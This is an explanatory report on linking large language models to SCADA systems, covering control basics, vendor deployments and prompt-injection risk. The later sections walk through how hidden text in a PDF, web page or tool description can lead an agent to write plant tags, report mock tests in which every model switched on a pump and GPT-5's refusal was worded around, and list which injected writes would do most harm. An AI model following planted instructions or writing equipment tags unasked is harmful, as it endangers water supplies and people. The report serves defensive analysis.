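# Large language models and SCADA systems in critical infrastructure: the risks of connecting them and the case for restricting their role

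## What does a SCADA system do?

Supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA, is the software and networks that operators use to monitor and control equipment spread over a wide area. Water companies use it to watch reservoir levels and start pumps from a single control room. Electricity grids, oil and gas pipelines and railways use similar systems. SCADA is one branch of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. Vendors and operators have begun to connect large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to SCADA. The models summarise alarms, advise operators and, in some products, change settings. The good or harm such a model could do depends on where it connects to the chain that runs from a sensor to the control room and back to a pump.

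In a small, hypothetical waterworks, two pumps fill a tank, and each raises the level by 1 percentage point a minute (ignoring what customers draw off during a fill). A controller beside the tank has two modes. In automatic mode, it starts both pumps when the level falls to 40% and stops them at 85%, so a fill takes 22.5 minutes. In manual mode, it follows any command from SCADA. A level switch with no connection to the controller or SCADA shuts off both pumps at 95%.

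### From the tank to the screen and back

A sensor in the tank turns the water level into an electrical signal. The signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves and breakers in a fixed cycle. Some remote sites instead have a remote terminal unit, which does much the same job.

In the control centre, a SCADA server polls each site in turn for its values over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives polling intervals of 5 and 60 seconds as examples in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Between polls, the server also monitors for urgent alarms from the field. It stores each value under a tag, a name such as "tank 1 level", and compares it with the limits that engineers have set. The value then appears on the human-machine interface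 (HMI), the screens on which operators see the process and enter commands. A copy goes to the historian, the database of past measurements and events. With a 60-second poll and both pumps running, the level on the screen can be 2 points behind the level in the tank.

A command travels the other way. When an operator clicks "start" beside pump 2, the server sends the PLC a new value for the tag that holds the pump's on/off command. The PLC stores the value, and its program switches an output, which closes the contactor that feeds the motor. The water rises, the sensor registers the change, and the next poll updates the screen. Permission to change a tag's value, rather than only read it, is called write access.

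Many of the most important commands affect the pumps only indirectly. For example, operators adjust set points, the target values that a controller works towards, and leave the switching to the PLC. In automatic mode, a direct "start" command to pump 2 may have no lasting effect, because the PLC's own program recalculates whether the pump should run and replaces the value. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *PLCBench* that a real PLC can accept a write that its control logic then overwrites. A write that raises the stop level, or that switches the PLC to manual, would change how the tank behaves from then on. The effect of write access therefore depends more on which tags it covers than on how many.

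### The scan cycle and the clock

The PLC works in a loop called the scan cycle. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), the manual for a widely sold family of controllers, describes how the PLC copies the state of all its inputs into memory, runs the user's whole program on that copy, writes the results to its outputs, and starts again. In the manual's example, one cycle takes between 7 and 12 milliseconds. If a cycle exceeds a limit, 150 milliseconds by default, the PLC calls an error routine. It stops if the programmer hasn't supplied that routine or if the cycle runs past twice the limit.

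Because the PLC reads its inputs only once per cycle, a signal that arrives just after a reading waits for the next cycle. In Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time"*, a program that takes 10 milliseconds to run has an input-to-output delay of 12 milliseconds at best, 20 typically and 26 at worst. Under Rockwell Automation's *Execution Rules*, the PLC handles network messages after it runs the program and before it changes the outputs.

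Some equipment has to be faster, such as a protective relay, which detects a fault on a power line and signals a breaker to open. The standard for substation communication, IEC 61850, limits certain protection messages to 3 milliseconds from end to end, according to guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. NIST observes that humans may be unable to meet control timing reliably, which is one reason automatic controllers exist. Operators are slower because they have to notice a value, work out what it means and decide what to do. In the example tank, if the pumps fail to stop at 85%, the operator has five minutes before the level reaches 95%.

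If the radio link to the control centre fails while the PLC is in automatic mode, the PLC continues to start and stop filling the tank at the right levels, because that control loop doesn't depend on SCADA. In manual mode, the last command stays in effect unless the PLC's program includes a response to a lost link.

### Layers, and a safety system outside them

Engineers commonly describe these networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the latter being Australia's national cyber security centre, still treated it as a widely accepted framework in their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology. The waterworks fits into it like this:

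| Purdue level | What sits there | In the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, pumps |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server, HMI |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Maintenance planning, billing, email |

The same guidance typically places language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Older forms of machine learning, such as models that predict when a bearing will fail, appear at lower levels. A language model running on a server at level 5 can still affect level 0 if somebody gives it a way to write tags.

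Hazardous plants such as chemical works, refineries and nuclear sites also have a safety instrumented system, with separate sensors, logic and actuators that bring the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. Each safety function has a safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, that defines how reliably it must work. NIST notes that designers historically kept these systems physically apart from the rest of the controls, with no network connection between them. Some newer products allow the two to communicate, which gives operators a better view of the safety system but reduces the separation.

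The switch at 95% does this job on a small scale. It has one input and one action, and no message on the network can alter either. It was designed only to prevent overflow, so if the PLC is in manual and a command stops both pumps, the tank will empty without triggering the switch. Full-scale safety systems have the same limit, because engineers design them for events they have identified in advance.

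### Why the habits of office IT do not transfer

Restarting an office computer usually takes a few minutes of someone's time, but restarting the controller of a running process may halt production or leave equipment in a dangerous state. According to NIST, the top priority in IT is protecting data, while in OT it is human safety, followed by keeping the process running. Security measures that work well in IT can therefore be unsafe in OT. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible for email, but at a control console it could prevent an operator from stopping a pump in an emergency.

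The equipment is also old. NIST gives typical lifetimes of 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, and *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with four other US departments and agencies, describes life cycles of decades. Patching is slow because the vendor and the plant's owner both have to test an update, and the owner must then plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Some plants run operating systems that their makers no longer support. CISA warns that the kind of network scan routinely run in an office can knock an old device offline.

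The age of SCADA systems is most obvious in their protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages. Modbus, for example, dates from 1979, remains common and uses very short commands. The core of an instruction to switch one output takes five bytes, according to Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* (2006). The first byte is a function code, 05, which means "write a single coil" (a coil is an on/off value). The next two bytes give the coil's address, and the last two give its new state. The specification's example, in hexadecimal, is 05 00 AC FF 00, which switches coil 173 on.

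The receiving device checks that it supports the function, that the address exists and that the value is one of the two allowed. Then it switches the output and echoes the message back. It never checks who sent the message, so any computer that can reach it over the network, including an intruder's laptop, can start the pump. *Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution* (2021) lists several other industrial protocols with the same gap, including the basic form of DNP3, which many utilities use.

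The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* include a secure version of the protocol that encrypts each message with the standard used by websites and has both sides present digital certificates. Few operators have adopted such versions, although CISA said in February 2026, as quoted by MeriTalk, that they "have been available for over two decades". CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water and energy, to find out why. Help Net Security reports that upgrading a component could cost as much as the component itself, and that operators feared an expired certificate might block a critical safety message. The second worry is reasonable, given the priorities above. In the meantime, operators rely heavily on controlling what can reach the device, and any new connection has to cross that barrier.

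### Language models, agents and connectors

A large language model, or language model for short, is a program that is trained on a large amount of text and generates new text. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is given the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that engineers usually make this choice partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A PLC program, by contrast, always gives the same outputs for the same inputs and stored values. A language model's output can be an explanation for an operator, a control program for a PLC, or a request in a fixed format that other software can carry out.

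That last kind of output turns a language model into an agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the model receives a task, a list of tools and the history so far, and selects one action. An ordinary program called a runner checks the request, executes it and adds the result to the history, and the model then selects again. If an operator asks why the tank is low, the agent might request the level, receive "38%", request the state of the pumps, find both off, and then either report the fault or request a pump start. The operator's question and the data from the tools reach the model together as text, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, the model follows text it should have treated as data.

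An LLM agent is too slow to do a PLC's work. If a model takes one second to reply, a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle completes a hundred scans in that time. But the agent can change the values the PLC uses, as a human operator does.

To reach those values, the agent needs a connector, software that offers SCADA functions to a model as tools it can call. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside software. Physical MCP's *MCP Servers for Industrial Manufacturing* (2026) describes how a server advertises its tools, the program running the model calls them, and the server returns structured results. The person who builds or configures the connector, not the protocol, determines whether a model may start a pump. They do this by choosing which tools to offer and which tags those tools can access.

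On the plant's side, the connector often uses OPC UA, an industrial standard for exchanging data between equipment from different makers. According to the OPC Foundation (2025), the industry body behind it, the standard was developed between 2003 and 2006 and first used to link controllers with SCADA; it later spread to field devices and cloud services. Modbus identifies an item only as a numbered coil, whose meaning engineers must record separately, whereas OPC UA can describe the same item as the run command of a particular pump, with its data type and its relation to other equipment. *Presidential Welcome March 2026* (OPC Foundation, 2026) argues that the standard's value lies more in this information model than in the transport of data.

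Language models work well with descriptions of that sort. In April 2026, the OPC Foundation (2026) announced that it would convert more than 430 industry-specific models into forms that AI systems can search and query, including through MCP. Holger Kenn, who leads its AI working group, said that agents would succeed only if they were as correct and reliable as existing engineering methods.

Products that join the two standards are already on sale. Prosys OPC's *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* advertises an MCP interface between AI agents and OPC UA data. Enterprise DNA's *kukapay/opcua-mcp* (2026) lists an open-source connector with one tool that reads an OPC UA value and another that writes one. OPC UA supports authentication, which plain Modbus lacks, so a controller can confirm that a command came from the connector, but not whether the command was sensible or what text led the model to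 issue it.

Suppose the waterworks installs a connector with a write tool, and the PLC is in manual mode with the level at 60%. An agent starts both pumps and then does nothing more. The level passes 85% after 12.5 minutes, but the PLC doesn't stop the pumps, because in manual mode whoever is controlling them has to do that. The switch trips the pumps five minutes later.

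## Where are language models being connected to SCADA, and with what authority?

Vendors and operators have given language models very different amounts of authority, which can be divided into five grades. At the lowest grade, a model at the waterworks reads exported data, such as a file of last month's tank levels. At the second, it reads live data and can report that the tank is at 38% now. At the third, it may propose actions, such as starting pump 2, but the operator has to click "start" on the HMI. At the fourth, it may write with approval, which means it prepares the command and the connector sends it once the operator agrees. At the fifth, it may write alone, so it can start the pump without asking anyone.

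A model that only proposes commands and one that writes them with approval can look the same to the operator, who clicks once in either case. But a model that only proposes needs no write access, so an engineer can leave the write tool out of the connector. If the model sends the command itself once the operator approves, the connector must be able to write, and the approval is a software setting that somebody could later switch off.

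### Reading outage requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the high-voltage grid for most of the state. Power plants and transmission companies send it a request when they want to take equipment out of service for maintenance (a planned outage). Staff check each request for missing or wrong data, compare it with other records and run simulations. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 700 new requests arrive each day from across the western region that CAISO oversees, and that about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing the requests takes around 40 hours of analysts' time per day.

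Khuhro is a senior vice-president at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which built an assistant called Genie to take on part of this work. OATI announced a pilot with CAISO in July 2025. Genie reads the requests and any free-text notes in them, records of past outages, and CAISO's operating procedures. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the language model with the question. The answer can then cite its sources. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan present this as a way to reduce made-up answers.

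According to Latitude Media, separate agents extract keywords, find similar past outages and write nightly summaries. CAISO's staff tested each agent before OATI combined them. The models run in OATI's own data centres, which already held CAISO's data. Abhimanyu Thakur, an OATI vice-president, told Latitude Media that California would be the first state to actively manage outages with AI, but he also said "we're not really doing predictions here". Genie flags oddities in a request and points to the relevant paragraphs of a procedure, and CAISO's reviewers make the decision.

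The pilot led to adoption. Mainzer (2025), in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, listed it among the year's completed control-centre upgrades, without giving results, and in 2026 Khuhro described Genie as live in production. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work. The eight-minute figure comes from the vendor's account of a panel it convened, and excludes the reviewers' time. Thakur had named the total time operators spend on outages as the first measure of success, but Khuhro does not update the earlier figure of 40 hours or report how many errors Genie missed.

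In addition to Genie's work with documents, one of its agents now monitors critical outages continuously and alerts staff when conditions change. CAISO is separately testing models that forecast the spare generating capacity in each part of its region. These models are trained on sequences of measurements, not on text. CAISO is still comparing them with older forecasting methods and has not yet drawn any conclusions.

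### Advising operators on live data

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant works closer to the equipment, as part of a distributed control system, which does for a single refinery or chemical plant much of what SCADA does for a scattered network. The assistant combines live measurements and alarms with the site's history. One display shows scheduled and predicted events for the next few hours. When an alarm sounds, it shows the operator what colleagues did in similar cases.

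Honeywell promises in its product brochure, *Experion Operations Assistant*, that data stays on site and that operators see only guidance that a senior operator or other expert has approved. Nobody can approve in advance what a chatbot writes on the spot, so this check presumably applies to stored guidance and not to the chat feature.

TotalEnergies tried the assistant at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a unit that turns heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reported preliminary results in which the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. The product went on sale in March 2026, after a pilot phase that also included Chevron. Honeywell (2026) then reported an average warning of 5 to 10 minutes.

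Both figures come from the vendor, and a warning time means little without a count of false warnings. Suppose the waterworks installs software that predicts tank levels by extending a straight line through recent readings. With both pumps running, the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute, so at 71% the software predicts 95% in 12 minutes and warns of an overflow. It would give the same warning during every normal fill, because it doesn't account for the PLC stopping the pumps at 85%.

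It is also unclear how much of the forecasting a language model does. Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024) reported that analytic methods searched past data for similar patterns of alarms and the actions that had resolved them, while generative AI powered a chat feature. Honeywell said in March 2026 that language models analyse site data in real time to warn operators of impending problems. Either the design changed between the two accounts or one of them is imprecise. The pilot results are therefore evidence about the whole product and can't be credited to a language model.

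The operator decides whether to follow the advice. Control Global reported that operators could choose from a list of likely actions and start one with a single click. The product writes with approval if that click sends a command to the process, but only proposes actions if the click opens a procedure for the operator to follow.

Emerson sells comparable tools for power stations and waterworks as part of its Ovation control system. Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* describes the advisor as the first generative AI built into an automation system for those industries. The advisor runs on Emerson's hardware at the customer's site. An add-on described in Emerson's *Ovation Sequence Assistant Agent* (2026) helps when a start-up or shutdown stalls. Starting a turbine, for example, takes many steps, and each can begin only when certain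 conditions are met, such as sufficient oil pressure. The agent reads the sequence's logic along with live and past data, and explains what is blocking the next step.

Ovation also has older prediction software that combines expert rules, mathematical models and machine learning. According to Emerson's *Virtual Advisor Empowers Operators and Drive Efficiencies*, the software can alert operators or direct the control system to act. A plant could therefore give this software more authority than it gives its language model.

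### Research designs that leave the calculations to a simulator

Researchers at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies are developing eGridGPT, a grid assistant that connects a language model to a digital twin, a simulation of the grid kept up to date with live measurements. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki suggests using it to study 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes, or to make sense of an emergency that produces 1,000 alarms an hour. The model is meant to be small enough for a laptop and to run on site, partly because, according to Kroposki, the security rules for the North American grid currently allow no cloud services. However, Khuhro reports that another US laboratory has demonstrated ways to build cloud-based control-room software that complies with those rules.

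A related tool, SEA-IT, does more than advise. In Kroposki's example, an operator faced with a burst of alarms tells the tool to investigate. It detects that several substations have stopped sending measurements, that lines are overloading and that the grid's frequency is falling. It then prompts the operator for a yes or no on each of three steps: restarting the data link, rerunning the calculation of power flows, and redispatching generation. The operator approves redispatching, which changes the output of power stations, with the same one-letter answer as rerunning the calculation, which affects nothing outside the computer.

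*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) explains why the simulator should do the arithmetic. A language model can produce a plausible schedule that would overload a line, and its wrong numbers look exactly like its right ones. In the paper's design, the model interprets the request and chooses the tools, but a number reaches the user only if trusted software calculated it and it passed a separate check.

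They tested this by scheduling the charging of electric cars. A language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet as an agent that passed the problem to optimisation software. In a second test, the agent had to fix simulated grids in which the loss of equipment had pushed lines or voltages past their limits. It repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by 52.3%. In the other 22 cases, correct arithmetic wasn't enough for the agent to find a solution.

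### Writing the control program

Engineers use other language models before the plant runs. They write PLC programs, design HMI screens and configure devices in Siemens' TIA Portal, and Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent, on sale since 20 April 2026, carries out these tasks inside that software. According to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026), a reprint of the company's announcement, the agent reads the project's data structures, program blocks and parameters, splits a request into steps and writes the code. It then tests the result against the project's requirements and revises it until it is ready for an engineer to review.

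More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot. Siemens reports that the agent completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, with up to 80% higher "solution quality", but doesn't define quality or list the tasks behind the figures. One customer, an automotive line builder, provides a more concrete example. New engineers there could ask the agent which program blocks controlled a given station, and the time they needed to learn a project fell from weeks to days.

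The announcement does not specify where the model runs. Siemens supplied a similar earlier product, Engineering Copilot TIA, as a managed service (Siemens, 2025), which suggests that the earlier product's model ran on servers outside the customer's plant.

An engineering agent needs no access to live tags, because an engineer reviews its program and loads it into the PLC. Its authority is therefore a form of proposing, but its mistakes can last much longer than a bad command. If an agent writes the waterworks' program with a stop level of 98% instead of 85% and the engineer overlooks the error, every automatic fill will run until the switch trips at 95%, even if nobody uses the agent again.

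Language models can also build the SCADA system itself. Tatsoft's *AI-Native by architecture* describes a connector that lets a model such as Anthropic's Claude edit the tags, alarms and screens of a project in the company's FrameworX platform while an engineer watches. The model can change what it created, but anything an engineer created stays read-only until the engineer unlocks it. Tatsoft reports that an engineer using the connector went from an empty project to a working control loop, with a simulated process, in 11 minutes. It estimates that the same job takes two to six hours by hand, and acknowledges that the layout of AI-generated screens usually needs manual correction.

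Honeywell is working on something similar. In an example from Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow*, an engineer asks for controls for a fourth boiler based on those of the third, and the software drafts the diagrams and descriptions.

### General connectors to live tags

The products above come with a particular job. A general connector doesn't, so the customer decides what the model will do.

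In September 2025, Inductive Automation, which makes the SCADA platform Ignition, announced an MCP module that would give AI systems access to Ignition's tags, databases and configuration (Inductive Automation, 2025). Release was planned for 2026, and a free early-access version came out in February 2026. Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, the forum thread that introduced this version, warns that it comes with no support and no tools. Users write a script for each tool they want and can connect any model.

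The sample configuration in the set-up instructions uses an asterisk to give the model every tool in a project. Inductive Automation cautions that this may fill the model's context with irrelevant material, and explains how to list individual tools instead. A more serious drawback for a plant is that the model also gets any write tool an engineer later adds to the project for some other purpose.

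In Inductive Automation's survey of early users who downloaded the module, about 80% planned to use agents to help develop projects, for example by writing scripts and building screens. Data analysis and live troubleshooting were the next most common planned uses. About three-quarters of respondents used Claude Desktop, an application that connects Claude to other software.

Inductive Automation has delayed the full release and now plans it for February 2027. That release will include some ready-made tools and a web page for settings, and the early-access version will get no new features. In mid-2026, users on the company's forum were still struggling to connect, and several reported that Ignition rejected every request. One had connected Claude but couldn't use it because of data-security concerns. Another suggested running an open model on a local server.

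Tatsoft's FrameworX is more restrictive by default. Its AI functions, on general release since May 2026, use a language model that the customer supplies and can run inside the plant's network or in the cloud. Operators can ask it questions from an HMI screen, and scripts can call it to summarise a shift or suggest the cause of an alarm. The model can read live tags, alarms and their history, but it can't change a set point or acknowledge an alarm unless an engineer builds and enables a tool for that purpose. Tatsoft also advises customers not to let AI make emergency decisions or directly control safety-critical systems.

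TruOptim sells a gateway that gives assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot more than 50 tools for browsing, reading, writing and analysing OPC UA data. Write access is part of the standard offer, which starts at $990 a month plus cloud costs. The gateway runs in the customer's own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and passes plant data to the AI provider the customer chooses. The part installed at the plant only makes outgoing connections, so outsiders can't open one to it, but commands must still be able to come back through those connections for the write tools to work.

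Administrators can limit the gateway's permissions by role, site, data source and tool, and the gateway logs what the assistant does. These controls determine which tags an assistant may change. Unless a person must also approve each change, an assistant with write permission can change those tags without human involvement.

### Products that act for the operator

Honeywell describes its newest platform, Experion Cognition, as acting on the operator's behalf. Honeywell (2026) introduced it in June with a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. The company promises "automated decisions" as well as recommendations, and agents that actively manage abnormal process conditions. It didn't specify which commands the agents may send or whether an operator can veto a command before it is sent.

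There is little evidence from Ruwais. Honeywell says efficiency could increase significantly but gives no measurements. In the announcement it repeats the warning time of 5 to 10 minutes, but it had already published that figure for the Operations Assistant, which is now a feature of Cognition.

It is also unclear whether a language model makes the decisions in Honeywell's Experion Cognition. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes analytics, automatically generated HMI screens and small language models, all running on site. The analytics might choose an action and the language model explain it, or the language model might choose the action. A buyer would need to know which, because a language model's answers can vary from one test to the next.

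Honeywell has made similar promises for buildings and campuses. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reported in October that agents in Honeywell's Forge Cognition platform could "autonomously coordinate actions" across existing systems. A pilot is under way at an Nvidia campus.

The table below sorts the main deployments by the highest authority their makers clearly describe. General connectors appear twice because their authority depends on the tools the customer adds.

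| Authority | Deployment | Stage | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read exported data | OATI Genie, for outage requests | In production at CAISO | Reviewers |
| Read live data | Ovation Sequence Assistant | Product | Operators |
| Read live data | FrameworX with default settings; Ignition's MCP module with read tools only | Product; early access | Operators or engineers |
| Propose | Experion Operations Assistant | Product | Operators, possibly by a click that sends the command |
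| Propose | eGridGPT | Research design | Operators |
| Propose | Eigen Engineering Agent | Product | The engineer who loads the program |
| Write with approval | SEA-IT | Research design | The tool, after the operator answers yes |
| Write alone | TruOptim's gateway, or another connector with a write tool, if there is no approval step | Product or early access | The model, within its permissions |
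| Write alone | Experion Cognition | Proof of concept, with sale planned for late 2026 | The software; the language model's part is unclear |

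## How can text that a model reads become a command to equipment?

An agent chooses its next action based on all the text in its context, and an attacker may have written part of that text. If the agent also has a tool that writes tags, a sentence in a supplier's PDF can cause it to start a pump. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) divides this kind of attack, called prompt injection, into direct attacks, in which the attacker types instructions to the model, and indirect attacks, in which the attacker plants them in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. An indirect attacker only has to get the model to read a document, while a direct attacker at the waterworks would need to reach the chat window, and anyone who can do that may be able to reach the HMI too.

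### From a sentence in a PDF to a running pump

Suppose an engineer at a waterworks uses an LLM assistant connected to both email and SCADA. A supplier emails a quotation as a PDF that contains a hidden instruction to start pump 2.

1. The engineer asks for a summary of the quotation. The runner, the program that operates the agent, sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of every tool on both connectors, and the engineer's request.
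2. The model requests the document. The runner fetches it and adds the full text to the context, including the hidden line.
3. The model generates its next output from the whole context. If the attack works, that output is a request to use the SCADA write tool, with the tag for pump 2 and the value "on".
4. The runner confirms that the request has the right format and passes it to the connector.
5. The connector, which has already logged in to the SCADA server with its own account, sends the write. The server accepts it and passes the new value to the PLC.
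6. The connector reports success, and the model writes the summary.

Every program in this sequence works as designed, and the attacker needs no password. The SCADA server receives a valid command from an account that has permission to send it.

The weakness is in step 3. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary programs take different kinds of input through separate channels, while an agent keeps everything in a single context. Markers show which part came from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model processes it all as one sequence. Training makes the model favour the developer and the user, but nothing enforces that preference, so the model can follow text from a tool if it imitates a trusted instruction well enough. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026)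 reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' tools to misplaced trust of this kind.

An injection can also be harder to notice than an unwanted pump start. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight*, injected text can change the values the model sends to a tool, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls. If the engineer asks the assistant to set the tank's stop level to 80%, a hidden line could make the model send 98% instead. The log entry would not raise suspicion, because the engineer expected a write to that tag.

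*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers can use an agent's permission to read one thing to trigger a write somewhere else. Checking each connector separately would miss this problem. At the waterworks, the email connector might be read-only, and the SCADA connector might accept requests only from the engineer's assistant. Together, they still give anyone who can email the engineer a possible route to the pumps.

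### Where the text can come from

A plant's assistant may read text from many sources, and some are much easier for an outsider to reach than others.

| Carrier | Who could plant text in it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email or attachment | Anyone who has the address | When it summarises messages |
| Web page | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there | When it looks up a fault code |
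| Manual or procedure | The supplier, or anyone who can edit the stored copy | When it answers a question about equipment |
| Maintenance ticket | Staff and contractors | When it plans or reviews work |
| Alarm text | Whoever configures the alarm or the device that sends it | When it explains an alarm |
| Tag description | Engineers, or the supplier of an imported configuration | When it looks for the right tag |
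| Tool description | The connector's author | Whenever the runner loads the list of tools |

The risk lies in the free text that accompanies measurements, because a measured value such as a tank level of 38% can't hold a written instruction. OPC UA's detailed descriptions make a plant easier for a model to understand, but they also add text that someone could tamper with. At CAISO, Genie reads free-text notes that outside companies attach to their outage requests. An instruction hidden in a note might distort a summary, but Genie only advises reviewers and is not described as having any way to switch equipment.

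People often can't see the planted text. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 27 described attacks that concealed the instructions, for example by encoding them or burying them in a long document. The effect can also be delayed. Chu describes how a document found in a routine web search can corrupt the agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

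Tool descriptions are the least obvious place to hide malicious instructions. An MCP server provides a description of each of its tools, which goes into the model's context. In an attack called tool poisoning, the server's developer hides instructions in one of these descriptions, and the model may follow them even if the user never asks for that tool.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven programs that connect models to MCP servers. Five didn't check the servers' tool descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model. Some asked the user to approve each call but showed the full inputs only if the user scrolled sideways. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier test of 20 agents, in which poisoned descriptions worked up to 72.8% of the time and every agent refused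 fewer than 3% of them.

The poisoned connector could be unrelated to SCADA. If the engineer adds a weather connector to the same assistant, its description could contain instructions to use the SCADA write tool. Inspecting the connector when it is installed doesn't rule this out, because a developer can change a tool's definition later, as Gaire and colleagues note.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes some attacks easier. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers and found success rates 23% to 41% higher than in equivalent systems without MCP. They attribute this partly to trust in one server extending to others connected to the same assistant. MCP also has no way to verify that a server is entitled to the permissions it claims.

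### Two tests on mock SCADA systems

In 2025, veganmosfet, a pseudonymous blogger on industrial security, tried this kind of attack on two imitation SCADA systems. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the blogger connected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of Siemens' WinCC SCADA software through an open-source MCP connector that could read and write tags.

The hidden text was in a PDF attached to an email. A person would see an ordinary request for a salary review, but the page also contained an encoded instruction in tiny white letters on a white background. The user asked only for a summary. Claude wrote one but also called the write tool, which switched on the mock pump. In the scenario, the engineer had grown tired of approving tool requests and clicked "always accept", so nobody had to confirm the write. The damaged machines that the post describes are also part of the scenario,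 and no real pump ran.

Later that year, in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, veganmosfet repeated the attack using a home-made agent, six models and text hidden on a web page. The agent could fetch pages, read files, and list, read or set the tags of a mock SCADA system. Its standing instructions were to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else. The write tool's description also included a warning that the tool controlled real industrial equipment.

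All six models switched on the pump. The same hidden text worked on all four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These ranged from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a separate text. GPT-5 took the most effort because it refused to write without explicit permission until the author found wording that got around this. The author later asked one of the open-weight models why it hadn't sought permission, and it replied that it had been following the web page's instructions.

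A model's input may do little to separate data from instructions. In the log for the smallest model, the software placed each tool call's result in a turn labelled as the user's, and only a tag inside that turn marked it as tool output.

These tests show that the route exists, but not how often an attack along it would succeed. Both are by one author, who doesn't say how many texts failed or how often the successful ones worked when repeated. The second agent had no approval step. Developers have since released several generations of models. Neither mock-up had a PLC program or a separate safety device that could have limited the effect of the write.

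### What the tank's own controls would stop

The waterworks has both. Suppose the tank is at 60%, both pumps are off and the level is slowly falling. An injected command then sets pump 2's tag to "on".

In automatic mode, the PLC doesn't start a fill until the level reaches 40%, so its program sets the value back to "off" within about one scan cycle, or roughly a hundredth of a second.

In manual mode, the PLC executes the command. With one pump running, the level passes 85% after 25 minutes and reaches 95% after 35, when the level switch cuts the power. After the next poll, the HMI shows that the pump is running, so an operator has about half an hour to notice and stop it.

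An attacker who understood the plant could choose a more harmful tag:

| Injected write | PLC in automatic | PLC in manual |
|---|---|---|
| Start pump 2 | The PLC reverses it almost at once | The pump runs until the switch trips at 95% |
| Raise the stop level from 85% to 98% | The next fill runs until the switch trips at 95% | No effect until somebody returns the PLC to automatic |
| Change the mode to manual | The pumps stay off, and the tank can run empty | No effect, because the PLC is already in manual |

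Changing the mode is the most dangerous of these writes because no automatic device responds to it. The PLC would no longer start a fill at 40%, and the level switch protects only against overflow, so customers would lose their water unless an operator noticed the change or the falling level.

An attacker may not need to know the tag names. The connector in the second mock test had a tool that listed every tag, and the text that worked on GPT-5 contained instructions for several tool calls in a row. An attacker could therefore hide text instructing an agent to find the mode tag, switch the PLC to manual and then start both pumps. But each extra step is another chance for the model to refuse or make a mistake.

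### How often do attacks succeed?

Current models resist most injection attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and several model developers. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

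Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that called specialised tools, as an agent with a SCADA connector does, and less often against agents that wrote code or operated a computer screen. A single attempt is probably less likely to succeed in practice, because the participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. However, none of the settings that Dziemian and colleagues list is an industrial plant, and the closest is home automation.

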